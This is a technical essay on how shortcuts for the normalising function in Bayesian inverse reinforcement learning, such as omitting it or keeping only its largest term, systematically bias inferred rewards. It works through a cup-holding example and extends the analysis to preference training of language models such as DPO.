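# Systematic bias from computational shortcuts in Bayesian inference of values

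## How values are inferred from behaviour, and which step cannot be computed

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what the person does. It searches for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or courses of action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with that rule and searches for behaviour that scores well. Engineers use it because people can often show what they want far more easily than they can write it down as a formula. The same difficulty arises with language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat text generation as a decision problem with one missing part, the reward. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers have to learn one from human data.

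Behaviour alone never settles the matter. As Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) note in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. (A rule that gives every outcome the same score makes all behaviour optimal, and so fits anything.) Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning therefore keeps many candidates in play and attaches a probability to each. The prior holds the probabilities before any behaviour comes in. The likelihood is the probability that a person with a given reward function would have behaved as this person did. Multiply the two for every candidate, rescale so that the results add up to one, and the outcome is the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data. With θ for the parameters of a candidate reward function and ξ for a trajectory, meaning one complete course of action:

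P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ) · P(θ)

*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) uses robot-arm problems in which a trajectory ξ is the sequence of states the arm passes through. Typically, θ is a list of weights on features such as the distance from the table or the tilt of a cup, and the total reward R(ξ, θ) is the weighted sum of those features along the trajectory.

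A whole posterior is more useful than a single best guess because its spread measures how uncertain the estimate is. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread to choose cautious policies and to decide which demonstration to request next. Both uses fail if the spread is wrong. For example, a robot whose posterior is too narrow stops requesting demonstrations while its estimate is still inaccurate.

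### The Boltzmann model

The likelihood requires a model of how people act on their values. Assuming perfect choice is risky, since a single clumsy demonstration would then rule out the true reward function for good. The usual alternative is the Boltzmann model, under which a person picks a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(β R(ξ, θ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β R(ξ′, θ)) dξ′

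The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity only the best ones keep any probability. For any fixed β in between, the relative probability of two trajectories depends only on the difference in their rewards. A trajectory that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and about 148 times as likely at β = 5.

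Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls Boltzmann rationality the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from axioms. The central axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other options are available. If better options must also be more likely to be chosen, the exponential form is the only one possible with three or more options. Pitis offers this as a rule for designing agents, which does not show that people choose this way. The axiom also fails when options are nearly identical. If one route goes right and two almost identical routes go left, and all three are equally good, the formula predicts that two-thirds of people will go left.

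Z(θ) is the normalising function, the total of exp(β × reward) over everything the person could have done. Dividing by it turns a raw score into a probability, and its value depends on θ. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe its purpose as calibration, because a reward function that raises the score of every trajectory also raises Z(θ) and so gains no advantage. Dividing by Z(θ) also puts broad objectives, under which many trajectories are nearly optimal, at a disadvantage to narrow ones, under which only a few are. A broad objective spreads its probability over many trajectories, so each one it fits is weak evidence for it.

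How hard Z(θ) is to compute depends on how many options the person had. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same formula to many kinds of human feedback by changing the set of options. When a person compares two trajectories, Z(θ) has two terms and is easy to compute. The same is true when a person chooses between switching a robot off and letting it run, and in the Bradley–Terry model used to train language models on human preferences, which Pitis counts as a case of Boltzmann choice. But when a person gives a demonstration, they implicitly choose among all the trajectories they might have shown, and Z(θ) has to cover all of them.

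### Why one normaliser cancels and the other does not

For an arm that moves continuously, that integral usually has no formula, and there are too many trajectories to enumerate. Even if each of seven joints had only ten possible settings at each of ten moments, there would be 10⁷⁰ trajectories.

Bayes' rule contains another integral as well. The rescaling step divides by P(data), the likelihood times the prior, added up over all reward functions. When θ is continuous this rarely has a closed form either, but statisticians have a standard way around it: Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples from a distribution by a guided random walk. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the walk stands at some θ, a random draw proposes a nearby θ′, and the algorithm computes how much more probable θ′ is:

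P(θ′ | ξ) / P(θ | ξ) = [exp(β R(ξ, θ′)) P(θ′)] / [exp(β R(ξ, θ)) P(θ)] × Z(θ) / Z(θ′)

If the ratio is above one, the walk moves to θ′. If it is below one, the walk moves with probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays put. Over many steps, the walk visits each θ in proportion to its posterior probability. P(data) is the same for both candidates, so it cancels from the ratio and need not be known. Z differs between θ and θ′, so the factor Z(θ)/Z(θ′) remains in the ratio at every step.

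*MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2006) explains that such posteriors are called doubly intractable because MCMC is exact only after infinitely many steps, and each step contains a computation that is itself infeasible. More data makes the factor Z(θ) matter more. With K independent demonstrations, it is raised to the power K in Hoegerman and Losey's version of the posterior. The statistics literature offers many workarounds, but *IID Sampling from Doubly Intractable Distributions* (2021) gives the opinion that none had yet been convincingly shown to be reliable and accurate, particularly with many parameters. That paper was also proposing a method of its own.

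In some problems, even a single term of the sum takes a lot of computation. Inverse reward design treats the reward function an engineer wrote only as evidence about the one the engineer meant. Z(θ) then sums over all the reward functions the engineer might have written, and each term requires planning what the robot would do under that function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the normaliser for the likelihood needs a policy for every alternative, while the one for the posterior needs no additional planning.

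Other researchers apply the Boltzmann model one action at a time. In the version that Bajgar and colleagues use, an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q, the action's Q-value, is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The normalising sum over actions is easy to compute when there are only a few. But finding the Q-values means solving a new planning problem for each θ, so the difficulty moves from the sum to the planning. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) gives this inner planning as the reason MCMC over reward functions is computationally demanding.

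### A cup, two hypotheses and an exact answer

Hoegerman and Losey illustrate the problem with an example small enough to solve exactly. A robot is learning how to hold a cup. The angle s runs from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical), and a demonstration consists of a single angle. The reward is

r(s, θ) = −5(s + 1) cos θ − (π/2 − s) sin θ

and there are only two hypotheses. If θ = 0, the person wants the cup horizontal, and the reward is −5(s + 1), which falls by 5 for every radian of tilt. If θ = π/2, the person wants it vertical, and the reward is −(π/2 − s), which falls by only 1 per radian away from upright. "Horizontal" is thus the narrow objective. At β = 1, a person who wants the cup horizontal holds it within 8 degrees of the ideal half the time, whereas a person who wants it vertical needs a margin of 29 degrees to do the same.

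We assume that the two hypotheses have equal prior probability and that the person holds the cup at s = 0. Both integrals have closed forms, Z(0) = e⁻⁵(1 − e^(−5π/2))/5 and Z(π/2) = 1 − e^(−π/2).

| Quantity at β = 1, demonstration s = 0 | Horizontal (θ = 0) | Vertical (θ = π/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the demonstration | −5 | −1.57 |
| exp(reward) | 0.00674 | 0.208 |
| Z(θ) | 0.00135 | 0.792 |
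| Likelihood (density per radian) | 5.00 | 0.262 |
| Posterior probability | 95% | 5% |

The demonstration has a lower reward under "horizontal" (top row) than under "vertical" (bottom row), even though it is the best possible angle for "horizontal" and the worst possible for "vertical". Rewards under different hypotheses are not on the same scale, and Z(θ) makes them comparable. The "+1" in the formula lowers the reward of every angle under "horizontal" by 5. This shrinks exp(reward) and Z(0) by the same factor, so it does not affect the exact answer.

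The random walk gives the same result. For a move from "horizontal" to "vertical", the ratio of the exponentials is about 31 and the ratio of the normalisers is about 0.0017, so their product is 0.052. The walk accepts that move roughly one time in nineteen and always accepts the move back, so it spends 95% of its time on "horizontal".

Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are useful in what follows because evidence from independent observations adds up in them. Here the log-odds in favour of "horizontal" are 2.95 − 6s. One demonstration at s = 0 contributes 2.95, and a second like it raises the probability of "horizontal" to 99.7%. The break-even angle is about 28 degrees, well short of halfway, because a person with the narrow objective would seldom stray that far.

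### Noise, a wrong model and a wrong computation

Inferred values can be wrong for reasons unrelated to Z(θ), such as chance. Under the Boltzmann model, a person who wants the cup horizontal will tilt it by 30 degrees or more about 7% of the time, and a single demonstration at 30 degrees leaves the exact belief in "horizontal" at 45%. The random walk adds its own chance error because it stops after finitely many steps. More demonstrations and longer runs reduce these errors.

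A wrong model of the person does not go away like that. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, derive how far real behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong by more than a set amount. They conclude that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations with a similar result. Always assuming a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, instead of using the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality, harmed inference far more than the differences between one kind of irrationality and another. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because a more distant one was out of view. Under the Boltzmann model, that walk makes sense only if the nearby reward was nearly as good or better.

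The remaining possibility is a wrong computation under the chosen model. The person behaves exactly as the Boltzmann formula prescribes and the demonstrations are plentiful, but the machine divides by the wrong Z(θ). Although exact arithmetic will not correct a bad model, a researcher who gets strange values out of the machine has to decide whether to change the model or fix the arithmetic, and cannot do so while both are in doubt. The computational error is also the more tractable of the two, because it can be measured against the exact posterior under the chosen model, which is 95% in the cup problem.

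### Why bias is worse than noise

A shortcut can make a computation noisier, or it can introduce systematic bias, an error in a consistent direction that averaging over more data or more runs does not remove. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) explains why bias does more harm than noise. The paper is about fitting psychological models whose likelihoods researchers can only estimate by simulation, but its argument also applies to inferring values from behaviour.

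The log-likelihood of a data set is a sum with one term per observation. Suppose each estimated term is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ, plus a constant amount b. Over N independent observations, the random errors partly cancel, so their sum has standard deviation σ√N, while the constant errors add up to bN. If σ = 1 and b = 0.1, the standard deviation and the total bias are both 10 at 100 observations. At 10,000 observations, the standard deviation is 100 and the total bias is 1,000.

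van Opheusden and colleagues tested this on a simulated perception experiment. One estimator ran a fixed number of simulations per trial, which makes it biased. The other kept simulating until a simulated response matched the real one, which removes the bias at the price of more variance. The unbiased estimator had the smaller total error from as few as ten trials, and its lead was overwhelming from a hundred. Pooling data from several people does not help the biased one, since that is just another round of averaging.

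Only errors that differ between reward functions affect the inferred values, because an error that is the same for every θ cancels, just as P(data) does. The √N rule assumes that errors are independent. If a machine estimates Z(θ) once and reuses the estimate for all K demonstrations, the random error in that estimate enters K times and, within that run, behaves exactly like a bias.

However, genuine evidence also grows in proportion to N, so a bias reverses the conclusion only if it outweighs that evidence. In the cup problem, a person who wants the cup horizontal supplies on average 1.75 units of log-odds per demonstration in favour of the truth. A shortcut that subtracts 1 unit each time slows the learning but still leads to the right answer. A shortcut that subtracts 2 leaves an average of −0.25, and after 40 demonstrations the typical odds are about 22,000 to 1 against what the person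 actually wants. A small bias may therefore do no lasting harm when there are only two hypotheses, but it does matter when θ is continuous, because there is nearly always a neighbouring value for it to favour. The posterior then peaks at a slightly wrong value, and more data narrows the interval around it.

Such a bias is also hard to detect. Murray and colleagues accept that approximate normalisers can give useful results, but point out that the resulting random walk no longer has the correct stationary distribution, the one it settles into in the long run. It generally still has a stationary distribution, so the walk converges, runs from different starting points agree, and the usual diagnostics pass. In the cup problem, a walk that left out the Z factor would also converge, spending about 3% of its time on "horizontal". Narrow intervals don't rule out bias, because their width reflects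 how sharply the computed posterior peaks, not whether the peak is in the right place. Noise shows up as low confidence, whereas bias can lead researchers to "confidently draw false conclusions", as van Opheusden and colleagues put it.

In most of machine learning, comparing the result with the truth would expose the problem. Hoegerman and Losey could measure their errors because they had sampled the simulated people's θ themselves, and in their study with real users they showed each participant the trajectory to teach. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a record of a person's true reward function, which is why it has to be inferred.

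Exact answers like the one for the cup are rare, so in practice some part of the calculation gives way to a cheaper substitute. The common shortcuts replace the following steps:

| Shortcut | Exact step it replaces | What the machine does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the normalising function | The integral Z(θ) over all trajectories | Sets Z(θ) to 1 for every θ |
| Keeping only the largest term | The integral Z(θ) over all trajectories | Uses exp(β × reward) of the single best trajectory under θ |
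| Sampling alternatives | The integral Z(θ) over all trajectories | Averages exp(β × reward) over a limited set of trajectories |
| Planning cheaply | Working out what a person with reward function θ would do | Runs a planner that looks less far ahead or stops early |
| Summarising the posterior | The full distribution over θ, including P(data) | Reports the peak, or fits a simple bell curve |
| Cancelling by simulation | The ratio Z(θ)/Z(θ′) in each MCMC step | Simulates a trajectory under θ′ and uses it to make the ratio drop out |

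## Leaving out the normalising function

The shortcut that needs the least computation is to set Z(θ) to 1 for every candidate reward function. The posterior then depends on how highly each candidate scores the demonstration, but not on how highly it scores the other things the person could have done. A reward function that gives everything a high score will therefore look plausible whatever the person does.

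In the cup problem, leaving out the Z terms reverses the answer. The log-odds in favour of "horizontal" drop from 2.95 − 6s to −3.43 − 6s. A person who holds the cup perfectly level (s = 0) contributes −3.43 to the log-odds, which gives a 3% belief in "horizontal" when the exact answer is 95%. The expression is negative at every angle from 0 to π/2, so no demonstration can count in favour of "horizontal". Someone who wants the cup level contributes −4.63 per demonstration on average, so after three demonstrations the typical odds are about a million to one against "horizontal".

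Assuming a more reliable person makes things worse, because β multiplies the whole of −3.43 − 6s. Hoegerman and Losey plot the error against β and find that, as β grows, a robot that ignores Z always learns "vertical". For a demonstration at s = 0, the belief in "horizontal" is as follows:

| β | Exact | With Z(θ) set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 15% |
| 1 | 95% | 3% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.1% |

### What the missing term was correcting

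At β = 1, omitting Z subtracts 6.38 units per demonstration. Five of these come from the "+1" in the reward formula, which cancels in the exact calculation but counts as evidence against "horizontal" when Z is left out. Only the remaining 1.38 units correct for "vertical" being the broader objective.

Deleting the "+1" leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but the shortcut now gives "horizontal" a probability of 83% after one demonstration at s = 0. Someone who wants the cup level then supplies 0.37 units on average, instead of the 1.75 from exact inference, so the robot learns slowly but reaches the right answer. An offset of 0.4 would make that average negative, while an offset of the opposite sign would push the belief towards "horizontal". The cup example therefore shows that the shortcut can fail badly, but the size of the failure depends largely on an arbitrary choice in how Hoegerman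 and Losey wrote the formula.

In general, omitting Z(θ) favours whichever candidate has the larger Z(θ). Breadth and a high constant both make Z(θ) large. Predicting the direction of the bias in a real problem therefore requires at least a rough idea of how Z(θ) varies with θ.

The same thing happens when θ is a continuous list of weights and the reward is θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) stands for the feature totals of trajectory ξ. With K demonstrations, the slope of the exact log-likelihood in θ is

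β × [ Σ Φ(ξᵢ) − K × (average Φ expected from a person with weights θ) ]

The evidence moves the estimate of θ until the demonstrated features match those that a person with that θ would typically produce. In the slope of the log-likelihood, the typical features are subtracted from the demonstrated ones, and this subtracted term comes from Z(θ). Without it, the slope is the same everywhere and never reaches zero, so with a flat prior the posterior peaks at the edge of the range of θ the designer allows.

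For example, suppose a robot's gripper can move between 0.8 and 1.0 metres above a table, and θ is either +1 (the person likes height) or −1 (the person dislikes it). The person lowers the gripper to 0.8 metres, the minimum. At β = 1, the calculation without Z gives odds of 5 to 1 that the person likes height, because 0.8 is positive. The exact odds are 1.2 to 1 that the person dislikes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the exact posterior does not depend on where a feature has its zero, so measuring height from the ceiling instead would change only the first result.

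### When the omission is harmless

Hoegerman and Losey's Proposition 1 states that a robot can ignore Z when Z does not depend on θ. The proof is one line, since a constant factor cancels in Bayes' rule as P(data) does. Other constants can be left out for the same reason. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, drops the environment's transition probabilities because they are the same under every reward function.

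Proposition 2 concerns rewards of the form θ · Φ(ξ), where θ has length 1. According to Hoegerman and Losey, Z is then the same for every θ if and only if the possible feature vectors form a sphere centred at zero, so that they all have the same length.

The gripper example is enough to test this claim. In one dimension, the only vectors of length 1 are +1 and −1, and a "sphere" is just two points, −σ and σ. If the robot measures height from the midpoint, the feature takes values across the whole interval from −0.1 to 0.1. Every trajectory at a given height above the midpoint has a counterpart equally far below, so Z(+1) equals Z(−1), and leaving out Z gives the exact answer of 1.2 to 1. Since an interval is not a sphere, the "only if" is false. In higher dimensions, a solid ball evenly filled with trajectories is also a counterexample. The printed proof relies on every trajectory having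 a counterpart with the same score under the other θ, but its assertion that only a sphere allows this is wrong, because a solid ball does too.

The "if" half needs an extra assumption because Z is a sum over trajectories, and many trajectories can share the same features. Suppose every trajectory has a feature value of −1 or +1 (a sphere in one dimension), and nine-tenths of them have +1. At β = 1, Z(+1) is then about four times Z(−1).

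For θ of length 1, Z(θ) is constant at every β if and only if the distribution of features over trajectories looks the same in all directions. Hoegerman and Losey's practical conclusion still holds after this correction, because real features such as tilt and distance from a table have different ranges and tend to vary together. Centring each feature on its average over the possible trajectories removes the arbitrary constant, and rescaling the features to equal spread and zero correlation removes the next-largest term when β is small. However, finding those averages generally means sampling trajectories, and the same sample could be used to estimate Z(θ) itself.

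The restriction to length 1 also matters, because symmetry makes Z the same for every direction of θ but not for every length. With centred features, Z grows with the length of θ, which measures how strongly the person cares. Without the restriction, leaving out Z therefore exaggerates the strength of the person's preferences.

### How the term goes missing in print

The normalising function is easy to leave out because researchers often write the Boltzmann model as P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ, θ)). This is correct when θ is fixed and the trajectory ξ varies. Applying Bayes' rule, however, means fixing ξ and varying θ, so the factor omitted by the "∝" is no longer constant.

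The error appears in the paper that introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They give each observed action a likelihood of exp(α × Q) divided by a normaliser, where α is a rationality parameter. In the posterior, they merge this normaliser and P(data) into a single constant, Z′. They say Z′ is hard to compute, but their sampler needs only ratios, "so this is not a problem". P(data) does cancel in those ratios, but the likelihood's normaliser does not, because it depends on the Q-values and therefore on the reward function. Their proof that the random walk converges quickly also omits this normaliser. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) repeats the posterior with a single constant.

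Taken literally, the printed formula favours high rewards everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.1 to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by 1 and leaves behaviour unchanged. Yet at α = 1, ten observed actions would favour the inflated reward function by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Leaving out the normalising sum also saves negligible computation, since the algorithm already computes the Q-values of all actions in all states. The code may have included the sum even though the printed formula does not. Ramachandran and Amir report posterior samples very close to the true distribution in a 16-state problem, which would be surprising if the code had left it out.

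In robotics, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, write the demonstration model with a "∝" and then reuse it as a function of the weights. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, do the same in a later version of the method. Both allow weights of any length up to 1, so Proposition 2 would not excuse the omission even if the features were perfectly symmetric. (Losey went on to co-write the analysis of what the omission does.)

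The damage should be smaller than in the cup problem, because both methods use demonstrations only to form a starting belief, then refine it by asking the person to compare trajectories. The number of demonstrations is fixed while the comparisons accumulate, so correctly normalised comparisons would eventually outweigh a bad starting belief. In simulations, the method of Palan and colleagues needed significantly fewer comparisons than a standard method without demonstrations. This reduction can't all be credited to the starting belief, because the full method also keeps the demonstration for the second stage, where the person ranks it against two generated trajectories. The simulations also don't show how much a correctly normalised starting belief would add.

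The two-option version of their comparison step replaces the exact probability of an answer with min(1, exp(difference in reward)), so the probabilities of the two answers add up to more than one. A candidate with all its weights at zero is indifferent to everything and gets the maximum score of 1 for every answer. If people sometimes answer inconsistently, more comparisons push the estimated weights towards zero. The direction of the weights can still be right, which is all a robot needs to pick the best trajectory, but the estimated strength of preference is wrong.

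*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) includes the normalising function in its printed likelihood, although Hoegerman and Losey cite the paper as an example of work that may not explicitly account for it. The likelihood divides each exp(c × Q) by the sum of exp(c × Q) over all actions available in that state, which is the normaliser that the action-by-action model requires.

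### Comparisons avoid the integral

When a person chooses between trajectories A and B, the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B | θ) = exp(β R(A, θ)) / [exp(β R(A, θ)) + exp(β R(B, θ))]

When a person chooses between two options, any constant added to both rewards cancels. In the cup problem, suppose the robot offers a level cup and an upright one, and the person picks the level one. At β = 1, a person who wants "horizontal" would do so 99.96% of the time, and a person who wants "vertical" 17% of the time. The belief in "horizontal" rises from 50% to 85%, with or without the "+1" in the reward formula. This is lower than the 95% from a free demonstration because the person rejected only one alternative. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a comparison between two options supplies at most one bit of information.

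A demonstration can sometimes be treated as a comparison. If the robot pairs each angle s with its mirror image π/2 − s and uses only the probability of the demonstrated angle within that pair, a demonstration at s = 0 again gives 85%. This discards some evidence but introduces no bias under the Boltzmann model. Jin, Petrich and colleagues (2018) use a related method in *Robot eye-hand coordination learning by watching human demonstrations*. They divide the probability of each observed action by that of its reversal in the same state, which cancels the shared normaliser. But they maximise this ratio instead of the two-option probability, and they keep it from growing without limit by restricting rewards to between −1 and 1.

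Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training language models on pairs of answers, relies on a similar cancellation. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, set out the derivation. Training aims for high reward while keeping the model close to its starting point, and λ sets how strongly it holds the model there. (The literature calls this β, but it is a different quantity from the rationality parameter.) For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible model π then satisfies

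R(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to that prompt. Z(x) is out of reach, but it is the same for all answers to x. Subtracting the rewards of two answers removes it exactly, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference.

### Where the cancellation breaks down

The subtraction removes Z only if both sides contain the same Z the same number of times. In some training methods for models that read images, the two sides have different Zs. To make a model rely on the image, these methods compare the probability of the same answer given the original image and given an altered one. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that the two images have different normalisers, which these methods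 cancel anyway. Their own method compares two answers to one image, then the same two answers to a similar image with the preference reversed. It outperforms earlier methods on five benchmarks, but it also adds other terms to the training objective, so the gain can't be attributed to the normaliser alone.

Conversations do not meet the second condition. In the formulation that *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses for dialogue, every turn contributes one copy of λ log Z. If the better conversation has eight turns and the worse one five, three copies are left over after the subtraction. Leaving them out gives one side a constant bonus for its length, much as the "+1" penalised "horizontal" at every angle. Ma and colleagues cut segments of equal length from both conversations, so the copies cancel. On a benchmark of simulated social tasks, their agent scored 8.56 out of 10 for reaching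 its goals in conversations with itself, against 8.29 for the best method that compared whole conversations. Cutting segments also removed irrelevant turns, which may account for part of the difference.

Feedback on single answers, such as a thumbs-up, provides no second answer to the same prompt whose reward could be subtracted to cancel λ log Z(x). *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two methods for such data. KTO measures each answer against a reference point, and BCO subtracts a common shift from the rewards before training a classifier to separate good answers from bad. A common shift can match λ log Z(x) for every prompt only if Z(x) is the same for all prompts.

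Matrenok and colleagues do this by replacing an answer's reward with the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. When the original scores are continuous, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z = λ(exp(1/λ) − 1), or about 2,200 at λ = 0.1. Since this constant has a formula, they can include it exactly in the training target. Leaving it out would still do harm, because it doesn't cancel when the model learns from one answer at a time. At λ = 0.1, every target would be about 0.77 too high, with rewards between 0 and 1, and training would no longer aim to make even the worst answers less likely. Learning from ranks also loses information, because an answer that narrowly beats all the others gets the same score as one that beats them by a wide margin. On programming problems, their model passed 32.7% of test cases on average, against 30.2%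 for DPO, with uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points.

Other developers keep the original rewards but replace the normaliser with a simpler quantity. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses a method that uses the average reward in place of λ log Z(x). The average never exceeds the true value, and the gap is larger for prompts whose answers vary widely in quality.

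## Replacing the normalising function by its largest term

Instead of leaving out Z(θ), a machine can replace it with its largest term, the value of exp(β × reward) for the best trajectory under θ:

Z_max(θ) = max over ξ′ of exp(β R(ξ′, θ))

If R*(θ) is the highest reward that any trajectory earns under θ, each candidate's score becomes exp(β × [R(ξ, θ) − R*(θ)]). The score depends on how far the demonstration's reward falls short of the highest the person could have earned. Finding the trajectory that earns the highest reward is an ordinary planning problem, and roboticists already have software for it.

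This shortcut removes the worst fault of leaving out Z(θ). Adding a constant to a reward function raises R(ξ, θ) and R*(θ) equally, so the "+1" in the cup problem cancels. For a level cup at β = 1, the log-odds of "horizontal" are π/2, or 1.57, which gives a belief of 83%. Deleting the "+1" and ignoring Z(θ) gives the same result, while exact inference gives 95%.

The remaining gap arises because the max approximation caps the scores at one. Hoegerman and Losey explain the intuition for Z_max as keeping the result at or below one, but a probability density can exceed one. For a level cup, the exact densities are 5.00 under "horizontal" and 0.262 under "vertical", which give odds of 19 to 1. The max approximation lowers these densities to 1 and 0.208, which reduces the odds to 4.8 to 1.

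When two objectives are equally broad, the cap does not bias the comparison between them. In the gripper example, liking height and disliking height are mirror images, so the max approximation gives the exact odds of 1.2 to 1.

### What Laplace's method includes and the maximum leaves out

The usual justification for the max approximation is Laplace's method, which approximates an integral by fitting a bell curve at the peak. Suppose that d numbers describe a trajectory and that the best one, ξ*, is not at the edge of what is possible. The slope of the reward is zero at ξ*, so close to it

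R(ξ′, θ) ≈ R*(θ) − ½ (ξ′ − ξ*)ᵀ A(θ) (ξ′ − ξ*)

Here A(θ) is the curvature matrix, the second derivatives of the reward at ξ* (the Hessian) with their signs reversed. The steeper the peak, the larger its determinant. Putting this expression into Z(θ) leaves the integral of a bell curve, which has a standard formula:

Z(θ) ≈ exp(β R*(θ)) × (2π/β)^(d/2) × det A(θ)^(−1/2)

The first factor is Z_max(θ). The second is the same for every θ and cancels, provided β is fixed. The determinant factor measures how many trajectories are nearly optimal. The trajectories whose reward is within a small fixed amount of the maximum fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to det A(θ)^(−1/2). The max approximation discards this factor.

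For each demonstration, the omission lowers the log-odds of θ₁ over θ₂ by ½ log(det A(θ₁) / det A(θ₂)). This amount is positive whenever θ₁ has the steeper peak, so the bias favours objectives with broader peaks. The amount does not depend on what the person demonstrates.

In high dimensions the loss can be very large. A trajectory for seven joints at ten moments has d = 70. If one reward function is twice as steep as another in every direction, it loses 24 units per demonstration, a factor of about 34 billion. Real candidates seldom differ that much in all directions, but a 5% difference in each direction still produces a loss of 1.7 units.

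The cup problem needs a variant of the formula, because both best angles are at the edge of the range and the reward is linear. The slope replaces the determinant, giving Z(θ) ≈ exp(β R*(θ)) / (β × slope). The slopes are 5 for "horizontal" and 1 for "vertical", so ignoring them lowers the log-odds of "horizontal" by log 5, or 1.61. The exact reduction at β = 1 is 1.38, because the distribution for "vertical" is so broad that the range of angles cuts off part of its tail. Including the slopes raises the belief in "horizontal" from 83% to 96%, close to the exact 95%.

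### When the cup learner becomes certain of the wrong objective

Under the max approximation, a demonstration at angle s has a log score of −5βs for "horizontal" and −β(π/2 − s) for "vertical". The difference, β(π/2 − 6s), is the log-odds in favour of "horizontal". It changes sign at 15 degrees for every β, whereas the exact log-odds at β = 1 change sign at 28 degrees. At β = 1, the approximation therefore counts a tilt of 20 degrees as evidence against "horizontal" when it should count in favour.

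What happens over many demonstrations depends on the average, β(π/2 − 6E[s]), where E[s] is the person's average tilt. For a Boltzmann chooser who wants the cup horizontal,

E[s] = 1/(5β) − (π/2) / (exp(5βπ/2) − 1)

At β = 1 this is 0.199 radians, which gives 0.37 units of evidence in favour of the truth, the same as deleting the "+1" did. At β = 0.5 the average tilt is 0.400 − 0.032 = 0.368 radians, or 21 degrees, and the average evidence is 0.5 × (1.571 − 2.211) = −0.32 units. The average evidence changes sign at β ≈ 0.75.

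| β | Belief in "horizontal" after one level cup: exact | With Z_max | Average log-odds per demonstration from a person who wants "horizontal": exact | With Z_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 69% | +0.70 | −0.32 |
| 0.75 | 92% | 76% | +1.24 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 95% | 83% | +1.75 | +0.37 |
| 2 | 99% | 96% | +3.51 | +1.94 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 99.96% | +8.26 | +6.65 |

Below β ≈ 0.75, more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong objective. After 40 demonstrations at β = 0.5, the typical odds are about 360,000 to 1 against "horizontal", while the exact calculation gives more than a trillion to 1 in its favour. The reversal appears only when the demonstrations are as noisy as the model predicts. Testing the code with a perfect demonstration would not reveal it, since a level cup still gives a belief of 69% in the right answer.

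This reversal does not happen with people who want the cup vertical. At β = 1 they supply 4.33 units per demonstration in favour of the truth, where the exact calculation gives 2.95, so the learner reaches the right answer but with too much confidence.

### Why a large β does not rescue the approximation

Hoegerman and Losey state in Proposition 3 that the error from using Z_max goes to zero as β goes to infinity. Their plot of the cup problem and the beliefs in the table are consistent with this. But the gap in log-odds widens with β, from 1.02 units at β = 0.5 to 1.61 at β = 5. The beliefs converge only because the genuine evidence keeps growing with β while the bias levels off.

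The proof splits Z(θ) into the best trajectory's term and the terms of N others, then lets β grow while N stays fixed, so the N other terms become negligible. This is correct for a person who chooses from a finite list with a single best option. But in a continuous space, there are always trajectories closer to the best one than any of the N, and their combined weight depends on how steep the peak is.

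A small change to the cup problem gives a counterexample. Suppose the robot already knows that the person wants the cup level, but not how much the person cares. A strict person loses 5 points per radian of tilt and a relaxed person loses 1. If the person holds the cup level, that action gets the maximum score under both hypotheses, so the max approximation leaves the belief in "strict" at 50% for every β, while the exact belief approaches 83% as β grows.

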